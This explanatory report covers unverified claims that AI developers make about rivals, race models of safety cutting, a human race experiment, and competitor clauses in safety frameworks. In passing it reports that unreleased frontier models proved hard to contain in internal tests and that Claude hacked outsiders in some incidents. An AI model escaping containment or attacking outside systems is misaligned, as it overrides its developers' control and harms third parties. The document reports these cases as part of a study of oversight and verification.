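# Unverified claims about rival AI developers' safety and capabilities, and the decisions based on them

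## What an unverified claim about a rival is and why it is hard to check

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it performs no more than about a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are frontier developers. Such companies commonly publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as refusals of dangerous requests, monitoring of use, limits on access and protection of the model's files against theft.

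An unverified claim about a rival is a statement about another developer that the people acting on it have not been able to check. It may well be true. Developers, investors and governments base decisions on such claims. Anthropic's framework, revised in early 2026, provides for delaying a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Whether Anthropic delays a model therefore depends partly on what it believes about models that other companies have not shown to outsiders.

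Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic know little about each other's work. Asked on stage about the safety of Anthropic's work the day before its expected stock-market debut, he replied, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

### Claims about capability, safety practice and motive

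Capability claims cover what a developer's models can do and the resources behind them. In spring 2026, OpenAI told some of its investors that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity available in 2025 and estimated that Anthropic had ended the year with 1.4 gigawatts, according to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Evidence for or against the estimate exists in buildings, power contracts and chip orders, even if few people can get at it.

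A claim about safety practice is about what a developer does to limit harm. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told his staff that the kind of safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon contract was "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". To test that, an outsider would need the contract and access to the systems running under it.

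Motive is even harder to check, because people often have several reasons for one act and there may be no record of which one decided it. Amodei also told staff that Altman was trying to make it easier for the administration to punish Anthropic. OpenAI suggested to investors that a shortage of computing power had influenced Anthropic's decision to limit its Mythos model to selected partners, though Anthropic had cited the cybersecurity danger. Beliefs about motive can also change without any new fact about the rival. ITHome's *Anthropic 离职研究员* ("Former Anthropic researcher") reports an open letter by a researcher named Zarkesh, who wrote after leaving Anthropic that he had held too many prejudices about Altman. He also questioned Anthropic's own motives, worrying that because its case for pushing the frontier rests on distrust of whoever else might lead, it has a standing incentive to interpret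 rivals' intentions negatively.

It also matters whether a developer is describing itself or a competitor. OpenAI could take the 1.9 gigawatts from its own records, while the 1.4 was an estimate for a competitor. A company has reason to flatter itself and disparage a rival, but it usually knows the facts about itself and often doesn't know them about the rival. Expertise in AI only partly makes up for this. Amodei argued that a model cannot tell whether a human is in the loop or where the data in front of it came from, and an engineer can assess that argument without inside knowledge of OpenAI, but his split of 20 and 80 per cent was, in his own words, a "general sense".

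### Unverified, unverifiable, false and deliberately false

In April 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told employees that Anthropic had inflated its stated revenue run rate of $30 billion by roughly $8 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI leaked memo slams Anthropic*. (A run rate projects recent revenue over a full year.) The claim was unverified at the time. Anthropic has since filed a registration statement for selling shares to the public, so outsiders can begin checking it. They might agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the run rate was "inflated", because Dresser's complaint was about accounting treatment.

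An unverifiable claim is one that outsiders have no practical way to check at the time. It can become verifiable later if a company publishes records or releases a model. Calling a claim unverified or unverifiable does not mean it is false, and a false claim is not necessarily a lie, because the speaker may be repeating an honest mistake. Disinformation requires a speaker who knows the claim is false, so an accuser has to prove both that the claim is false and that the speaker knew it.

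A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell whether a false claim is deliberate or sincere. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that around the start of October 2026 the company dismissed three employees who worked on safety and said that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". One of them, Mikita Balesni, called the reason a pretext and said he had never shared company secrets. OpenAI's explanation was deliberately false if he is right about the pretext, but false and sincere if managers acted on a mistaken report. Outsiders could not tell, because the evidence would largely be the sensitive information itself.

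### Why outsiders cannot look

The most capable models are often ones that nobody outside the developer can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources for the claim that both companies hold models far more powerful than those they have released, and that these have proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Readers cannot repeat those tests. Some output from unreleased models does become public. Mills mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, which an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of a research version of Claude. Mathematicians can check a written proof line by line, but they depend on Anthropic's account of how much of the work the model did. Observing data centres from outside does not help either. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*,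 a column in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering questions about recipes.

Training data and costs are mostly secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers yearly on what they disclose, reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and the computing power used for training were among the most opaque topics. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the 2025 edition added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But established companies also published less or published late. Meta issued no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Google was very late with its report for Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

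Developers keep quiet about safeguards because a detailed description helps people who want to get around them. Brundage and colleagues accept that many of these details should remain confidential. They also note that a developer may give certain customers a version with fewer restrictions, so testing the public product reveals little about that version.

Even when companies publish numbers, the numbers may not be comparable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure for all developers. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and lower is better. He conceded several difficulties, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists. Developers train on different mixtures of data and evaluate on different texts. The measure also misses gains from chain-of-thought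 reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, so two models with equal scores could differ a good deal in what they can do. OpenAI took its own measurements on a fixed snapshot of company code. Outsiders without that code cannot repeat them, so the results remain unverified after publication.

Confidentiality agreements restrict even people with inside access. Brundage and colleagues write that outside assessors usually work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developer can substantially influence what they examine, when they examine it, and what they publish. Employees also risk being fired. The three whom OpenAI dismissed warned that their firing was having a chilling effect on former colleagues, and Balesni said the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He feared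 that OpenAI would cut off METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, but OpenAI later announced that METR would be among the outside teams evaluating its models.

### How claims travel

With so little open to inspection, much of what circulates about a developer arrives by one of five routes.

- Leaked memos. Amodei sent his remarks about safety theatre to more than 2,000 employees, and the news site The Information published them.
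- Posts by executives. In January 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, warned users on X against ChatGPT and linked it to nine deaths. Altman called the claim misleading and replied with deaths connected to Tesla's Autopilot, according to Newsmax, which had the story from the New York Post.
- Briefings to officials. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders came from a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. The account comes from a critic, Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints the newsletter writer Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces.
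- Benchmark tables and other published scores. OpenAI's November figures run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 through 0.91 for GPT-4 to around 0.76 for a recent milestone. No other laboratory's figures are available, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes, so a reader who wants to place a rival on the scale has to guess.
- Staff who change employer. Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could end humanity.

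Details can change as a claim is repeated. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to what Coxon saw in three years "working at the lab", meaning Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he had been there four months. The two figures are consistent only if the three years include his time at OpenAI, which matters to a reader weighing his testimony about Anthropic.

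### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that is no harder to make when it is false than when it is true. A company's praise for its own safeguards is cheap talk, and so, mostly, is an executive's criticism of a competitor's safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, in a market without audits, responsible developers pay for their safety work, less cautious ones "can make similar claims at lower expense", and customers cannot tell the two apart.

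A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone whose claim was false. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. Someone who privately thought the danger overblown would have had good reason to wait, so his departure is good evidence that he believes what he says, though weaker evidence that he is right. He did not give up everything, since he still holds equity in OpenAI, a competitor. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, which deserves some extra weight because it does not help his case.

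A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere speaker would find it harder to make than a sincere one, and outsiders may not know whether that is true. Amodei counts the delay of Mythos among the sacrifices his company, Anthropic, has made for safety. If Anthropic had computing power to spare, the delay meant giving up revenue, which a company unworried about the danger would be unlikely to do. If it could not have served the model widely anyway, as OpenAI implied, it gave up little revenue, and an unworried company might have done the same. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei has acknowledged that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each item on his list.

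OpenAI's release of its training measurements raises the same difficulty. Pachocki wrote that the release gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepted that this was a real disadvantage. But a company with impressive figures also benefits from publishing them.

### How far a claim should move a belief

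The weight of a claim depends on how much likelier the speaker is to make it when it is true than when it is false. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then takes a simple form:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer has quietly dropped a safeguard, and a rival's executive then says that it has. The investor's initial odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If the executive is 1.2 times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 0.30, a probability of about 23 per cent. If he is 5 times as likely, they rise to 1.25, a probability of about 56 per cent.

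To put the same calculation in whole numbers, suppose that 20 out of 100 developers have dropped the safeguard. An executive who accuses freely will accuse 60 per cent of the guilty and 50 per cent of the innocent, a ratio of 1.2. That makes 12 correct accusations and 40 wrong ones, so 23 per cent are correct. A more careful executive accuses half of the guilty and a tenth of the innocent, a ratio of 5, and is correct in 10 cases out of 18, or 56 per cent.

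| Belief before the claim | After a claim with ratio 1.2 | After a claim with ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 21% |
| 20% | 23% | 56% |
| 50% | 55% | 83% |

The investor has to estimate the ratio, because nobody can measure it for a particular executive on a particular day. It should be near 1 for a competitor who profits from an accusation whether or not it is true, and higher for someone who would lose a lot by being wrong or who is speaking against his own interest.

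Other outlets can repeat a report without adding evidence that it is true. Mills published her Axios report on 24 November 2026. TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) appeared the same day, and The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), which credits Axios in its headline, appeared two days later. Once Axios had run the story, the other outlets were about as likely to carry it if the sources were wrong as if they were right, so each repeat has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely changes the odds. A reader who began at 20 per cent and gave each of the three reports a ratio of 5 would multiply the odds by 125 and end at 97 per cent. The evidence supports 56 per cent, the result of applying that ratio only to the original report.

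A later report strengthens a claim only if it brings its own evidence, such as a new witness, a document or a reply from someone who would know. Mills had more than one witness to begin with, but two dozen people who take part in the same internal debates may be passing on the same few observations. Sometimes the common origin is harder to spot. The suggestion that Anthropic limited Mythos because it lacked computing power came from an analyst, Ben Thompson. OpenAI cited him to its investors, Bloomberg reported what OpenAI had told them, and Mint reported Bloomberg's account. All four versions rest on Thompson's inference, unless OpenAI had evidence of its own.

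## What models and experiments say about beliefs about rivals

Economists and political scientists use models of technology races to study how a developer decides what to do when it believes a rival is close behind or careless. In these models, a competitor can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The models leave out a great deal, but a reader can change one belief, hold everything else fixed and calculate how much riskier the race becomes. Researchers have also paid volunteers to play a race of this kind against each other.

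### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

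A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and runs from 0 to 1. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The teams settle on a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own level of safety while the others kept theirs. Their choices depend on what they know about each team's capability. With no information, a team doesn't know any team's capability, including its own. With private information, it knows only its own. With public information, every team knows every team's capability.

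### How the leader's safety depends on the gap

Take two teams with public information, and call the difference between their capabilities Δ. The leader has chosen a safety level s. To beat it, the second team must make up the whole gap by cutting precautions, which means choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the second team, because its safety level is also its chance of success. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the second team. So it stays behind as long as

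(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e.

A leader who takes more precautions than Δ/e invites the other team to overtake. A leader who takes fewer runs extra risk for nothing, since it was going to win anyway. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader chooses

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recover it as a special case of a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a study of states racing for dangerous military technologies. They also calculate that the second team's safety is 1 − e times the leader's. As long as the gap is smaller than e, this makes the two teams' scores equal, so the leader cannot add any precautions without losing.

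Suppose, using numbers invented for this report, that enmity is 0.8 and the true gap is 0.4. If the leader knows this gap, it chooses a safety of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the leader hears that its rival has nearly caught up, and believes the gap is only 0.1, it chooses 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The chance of disaster rises to 87.5 per cent, although neither team's capability has changed.

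The calculation assumes that both teams share the false belief. The formula holds when each team knows the gap and knows that the other knows it too. If only the leader is mistaken, it has to guess what its rival believes, and the formula does not account for that guess. The rival will usually know better, since it can look at its own models. That knowledge would not help it in this example, because a team that is really 0.4 behind cannot overtake a leader whose safety is down to 0.125, even by dropping all its precautions. The leader still wins, but it has taken on risk to hold off a threat that did not exist.

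Beliefs about a rival's motives affect the model through e, the level of enmity. With the gap at 0.4, a leader takes full precautions if e is 0.4, but chooses a safety level of only 0.4 if e is 1. So if two companies come to believe that the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster, the chance of a disaster rises from zero to 60 per cent, even with no news about anyone's technology. Mistakes about capability can still reduce safety when enmity is low. At e = 0.4, the same misjudgement of the gap (0.1 instead of 0.4) cuts the leader's safety from 1 to 0.25, a bigger drop than at e = 0.8.

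The wartime race for the atomic bomb is the standard example of an overestimated rival. American scientists feared a German bomb, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. Some scientists also feared that a test might ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations made that look very unlikely, but Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Edward Teller and others kept worrying until after the first test. Fear of a German bomb cannot explain all the risks the project took. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who observed that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war.

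### When a rival seems out of reach

Overestimating a rival can also make a race safer, because a team that sees no chance of winning may stop trying. Suppose enmity stays at 0.8 and the true gap at 0.4, but the second team believes it is 0.9 behind. It thinks it would have to cut its own safety below 0.1 to overtake a leader who takes full precautions. To the second team, winning would then be worth less than 0.1, while the leader's success is worth 0.2, so it gives up. If the leader can count on this, it takes full precautions and the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to zero.

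In this illustrative arithmetic, even the deceived team benefits. It can expect 0.2, compared with 0.1 (a fifth of the leader's 50 per cent chance of success) if it had accurate information. But the arrangement lasts only as long as nobody checks. If the second team discovers the true gap while the leader is still taking full precautions, it can overtake with a safety level just under 0.6, which is worth three times as much to it as staying behind.

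In other models, a laggard is less certain to give up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, holds back from using a risky technology. A hostile laggard that is fairly close behind cuts corners to gamble for the lead, and the shared risk then falls if it catches up. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a wider gap never makes the race more dangerous. One difference is that the competitors in Stafford and colleagues' model learn over time, so they can either use the technology at once or wait until they understand it better.

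A claim about a large lead could therefore calm a rival or provoke it. To predict which, whoever makes the claim would have to know how hostile the rival is and how far behind it thinks it is, both of which are hard for outsiders to check.

### Whether more information makes a race safer

Armstrong and colleagues concluded, surprisingly, that information increases danger. Much of the support for that conclusion comes from the no-information condition, which is always at least as safe as the private-information and public-information conditions. A team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race, so it is reluctant to cut them. In a 2013 footnote, they argued that AI researchers were in roughly this position, because they knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. A company that has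 just trained and tested a model knows a good deal more, so for frontier developers the comparison between private and public information matters more.

When two teams each know only their own capability, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), so weaker teams choose less safety. At e = 0.8, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.5, whatever its rival's capability. If it then learns that its rival's capability is 0.3, a gap of 0.6, it can raise its safety to 0.75, but if it learns that the rival is at 0.8, a gap of 0.1, it drops to 0.125. Disclosure therefore makes some races safer and others much more dangerous, and the overall effect depends on how often the teams are close in capability.

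The model assigns each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by cutting corners on safety when μ is small. The chances of disaster below come from applying the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to two teams, using values chosen to show the pattern.

| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
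|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Compared with private information, publishing every team's capability lowers the risk in the first row but raises it where skill counts for more. With private information, the winner is reckless only if it is weak. A weak team wins only when the other team is weak too, so reckless winners quickly become rare as μ grows. With public information, the winner is reckless whenever the two teams are close in capability, which becomes rare more slowly.

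A team's choice of safety level also depends on how many rivals it thinks it has. With no information, safety is μ divided by the product of e and the number of teams. At e = 0.8 and μ = 1.2, a team that thinks it has one rival chooses 0.75, and a team that thinks it has four chooses 0.3. With public information too, more teams always mean more danger. With private information, extra teams can lower the risk when skill counts for a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be weak. In a newer model, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, 2026) find that above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

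#### Adding luck

In all of this the team with the higher score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, competitor 1, with a score of k₁, beats competitor 2, with a score of k₂, with probability

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

The number m measures how strongly the competitors' scores determine who wins. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues. A competitor whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 per cent of the time at m = 1, 77 per cent at m = 6 and 98 per cent at m = 20.

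Luck makes cutting corners less worthwhile. In a close race with no luck, a tiny cut in safety turns defeat into certain victory, but when luck matters a lot (low m), the same cut barely changes the odds. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with m under no information and private information, unless the risk is zero. Under public information, they prove only that risk is higher when m is very large than when m is near zero.

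Luck also changes which kind of information is safer. Under public information, most of the danger comes from near-ties, where a little luck does most to weaken the incentive to cut corners, so both competitors raise their safety quickly as m falls. Under private information, the danger comes from weak competitors who take risks to have any chance of winning, and they respond more slowly. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. This threshold is specific to those settings. As in the earlier model, having no information is never riskier than having private information.

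Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that m is hard to quantify in a real industry. They suggest that it is low in the early stages of a technology, when researchers don't know which approach will work, and high near the end or when a new product is a variation on an old one. They use how confident competitors sound about progress as a rough guide, so people can be wrong about m too. A developer who believes that progress is fast and certain will see more to gain from cutting corners, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype can raise the risk in this way. They assume in their model that everyone agrees on m. They suggest relaxing this assumption in later work, because a competitor who thinks its rival believes the race is decisive might cut corners without sharing that belief.

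#### Four historical cases

The paper illustrates its model with four historical cases, sorted by whether capabilities were public and whether the gap with the leader was small or large.

- Public and small: the space race. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik I in October 1957, the American government gave new priority to its own delayed programme, and it had a satellite in orbit four months later.
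- Public and large: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most countries without nuclear weapons know they are far behind and accept peaceful nuclear technology in place of a race they would lose.
- Private and small: South Africa's nuclear programme. The government built six weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match them.
- Private and large: the missile race of the late 1950s, in which the United States built up quickly after overestimating the number of Soviet missiles.

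The weaker side thought it was far behind in both the second and fourth cases, but on different evidence. Countries under the treaty know how they stand, while the Americans were relying on estimates and unsupported Soviet boasts. The Americans' position was similar to that of a company that hears unverified reports of a rival's lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked the cases to fit the model's categories, so the cases can illustrate the model but not test it. South Africa fits badly, since it is hard to see how a country with six bombs had only a small gap with the superpowers.

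#### Risk from the losers, and careless rivals

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, as it might if every test along the way carried some risk. They replace the winner's safety with a weighted average of both sides' safety, in which the winner's weight lies between one half and one. Giving the loser more weight makes the race more dangerous under all three information conditions, so it does not itself favour openness. Each competitor gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer, and the loser is likely to be the weaker and more reckless of the two. In their simulation, public information becomes the safer condition only when luck plays a large enough part.

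In another extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let competitors differ in how much they mind a disaster, and suggest that democracies mind more than autocracies do. They find that a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to its rival cutting corners. The same logic should apply to companies. A company convinced that its rival is careless has a reason to be less careful itself, and in the model it does not matter whether anyone has verified the carelessness.

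### When rivals can watch and respond

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each competitor chooses its level of safety only once. Real developers make such choices repeatedly and can also use information about their rivals to react to them. A company that can see whether its rival has slowed down can make its own restraint depend on that. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that secrecy, which lowers the risk in some of their cases, can also undermine the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

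*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can continuously adjust their speed between zero and a maximum. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves to stay at or below the threshold.

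Suppose two firms are level with each other and with the threshold. Racing together makes their profits grow faster but exposes them to disaster. Let h be the constant risk of disaster that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is in the model, and let g be the speed of the threshold as a fraction of maximum speed. If profits grow at a rate of v when both firms race, then pacing together is at least as good for both when

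h ≥ (1 − g)v.

The right-hand side is the growth they give up by slowing down. If racing would make profits grow by 10 per cent a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed, pacing is better once the risk of disaster from racing reaches 5 per cent a year. (These figures are again an illustration.)

Two firms may race even when pacing is better for both. Fudenberg and Koh find a middle range of risk in which racing and pacing are both equilibria, because each firm does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. In this range, an unfounded belief that the other side will never slow down can be self-fulfilling. Of the two outcomes, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, and only pacing is when it is high.

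They then suppose that a firm's newest models stay hidden for a fixed period before release. The longer that period, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival notices and responds, so cheating becomes more attractive and pacing harder to sustain. They take this as an argument for transparency about internal capabilities. However, the hidden lead in their model is real, and firms make no claims about themselves or each other, so the model does not cover a company that responds to a false rumour of cheating.

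Fudenberg and Koh's other paper on AI races, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is about trust. In its model, each firm may suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. With an intermediate level of trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small, falling roughly with the square of the odds that the rival is rational. Visibility also helps, because a firm that is thinking of stopping knows that its rival will see it stop. Claims that a competitor is reckless or obsessed with power do damage by lowering this trust.

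The disagreement about information therefore comes partly from differences in what people learn and when. A firm in a one-off race has a reason to cut corners if it learns that a rival is just as capable, while a firm that sees month by month that a rival is keeping its word has a reason to keep its own. An outside check on a developer's capabilities might have either effect or both, and none of these models includes both.

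### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paid volunteers played a simplified race online, each as a company with one competitor. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5. Unsafe also earned more in each round, whatever the competitor did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone further received a prize worth £2, or the two split it if they were level.

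A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum, which the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent for different groups. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

Fernández Domingos and Han's main hypothesis, which they registered in advance, was that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. The hypothesis failed, as players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both groups. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. Players' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices.

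The competitor's behaviour predicted players' choices better. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a round in which the competitor chose Unsafe as after one in which the competitor chose Safe. That difference would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70 per cent. The estimate depends on the method of analysis. When the effect is allowed to vary with the player's own last move and position, the odds are 1.9 times as high for a player whose last choice was Safe. In the type of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, which also allows some pairs to be more reckless than others from the start, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly misses conventional statistical significance.

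The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices (p = 0.11). The published coefficients also imply that players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory and caution against reading them as cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

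The experiment shows that some people respond to a rival's conduct even when they know the odds and the rules, but companies may behave differently. The players had an average age of 28 and spent about twenty minutes competing for a few pounds. They had no colleagues, customers or regulators, and each had a single opponent. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a serious AI accident could hurt people outside the race. Some developers have, however, written a similar response to rivals into their safety frameworks, with competitor clauses that let them relax their own safeguards if a rival does.

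The players also had much better information than any developer has. After each round, they saw their competitor's actual choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The only false statement they received was an error in the instructions, which gave the average race length as ten rounds instead of nine. *Humans Are More Diverse (2026)* reports a study in which AI language models played a version of the same game and behaved in more extreme ways than people did. The researchers also varied the level of risk in that study.

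Neither experiment varied whether the information about a rival was true. To test the effect of unverified claims, researchers could replace the competitor's real progress with a report that is sometimes wrong, tell players how often it is wrong, and let some of them pay to check it. Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding transparency and monitoring to later versions of their game, which would bring it closer to such a test. Until someone runs one, the argument that a false report can lead a developer to cut corners rests on the models and a few historical cases.

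## Safety rules and slowdown offers that depend on rivals

Several AI companies have safety frameworks that let them weaken their safeguards because of what a competitor has done or is about to do. To use one of these competitor clauses, a company has to judge a rival's model and precautions, usually from outside. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proposed that the whole industry slow down. Both had already accepted some delays of their own, but most of what they proposed would work only if their rivals slowed down too.

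### Marginal risk

Competitor clauses rely on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, rather than absolute risk, which is the total. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, says that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability.

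A model's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. A company can compare its new model with human experts, with the models available in some earlier year, with its own previous model, or with a competitor's. In an invented example, an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of building a certain weapon without AI, a 3 per cent chance with the best rival model and a 4 per cent chance with the company's new model. The new model adds 3 percentage points compared with a world without AI, but only 1 point compared with the rival model. If the rival then releases a model that also raises the chance to 4 per cent, the marginal risk of the company's model compared with the rival's falls to zero, although the company's model has not changed.

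Other industries seldom use a competitor as the baseline in this way. Williams and colleagues point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport rules do compare new systems with existing ones, but they set a minimum by requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Biosecurity is closer to AI, since one more laboratory working with a virus that others already hold may add little risk, but those laboratories work under strict government oversight.

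### What the clauses allow

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. The table compares the main versions of three companies' clauses about competitors.

| Framework | What has to be true | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless developer is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI would help to stop it | Loosen its own restrictions, in consultation with government |
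| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Another developer has passed a capability threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers have not adopted similar protocols | Hold back from adopting its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards, under four conditions |
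| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models are about as capable and have weaker security | Adjust its recommended level of security |
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead | End the delay of a dangerous model |

OpenAI announced its clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, and has two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. If a competitor releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if it does four things:

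1. rigorously confirms that the risk landscape really has changed
2. publicly acknowledges the adjustment
3. judges that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise meaningfully
4. keeps its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

The framework, which Williams and colleagues quote, also commits OpenAI to sharing information that supports its claim to be more protective. The framework extends to systems that a rival has developed but not released, which would be much harder to confirm.

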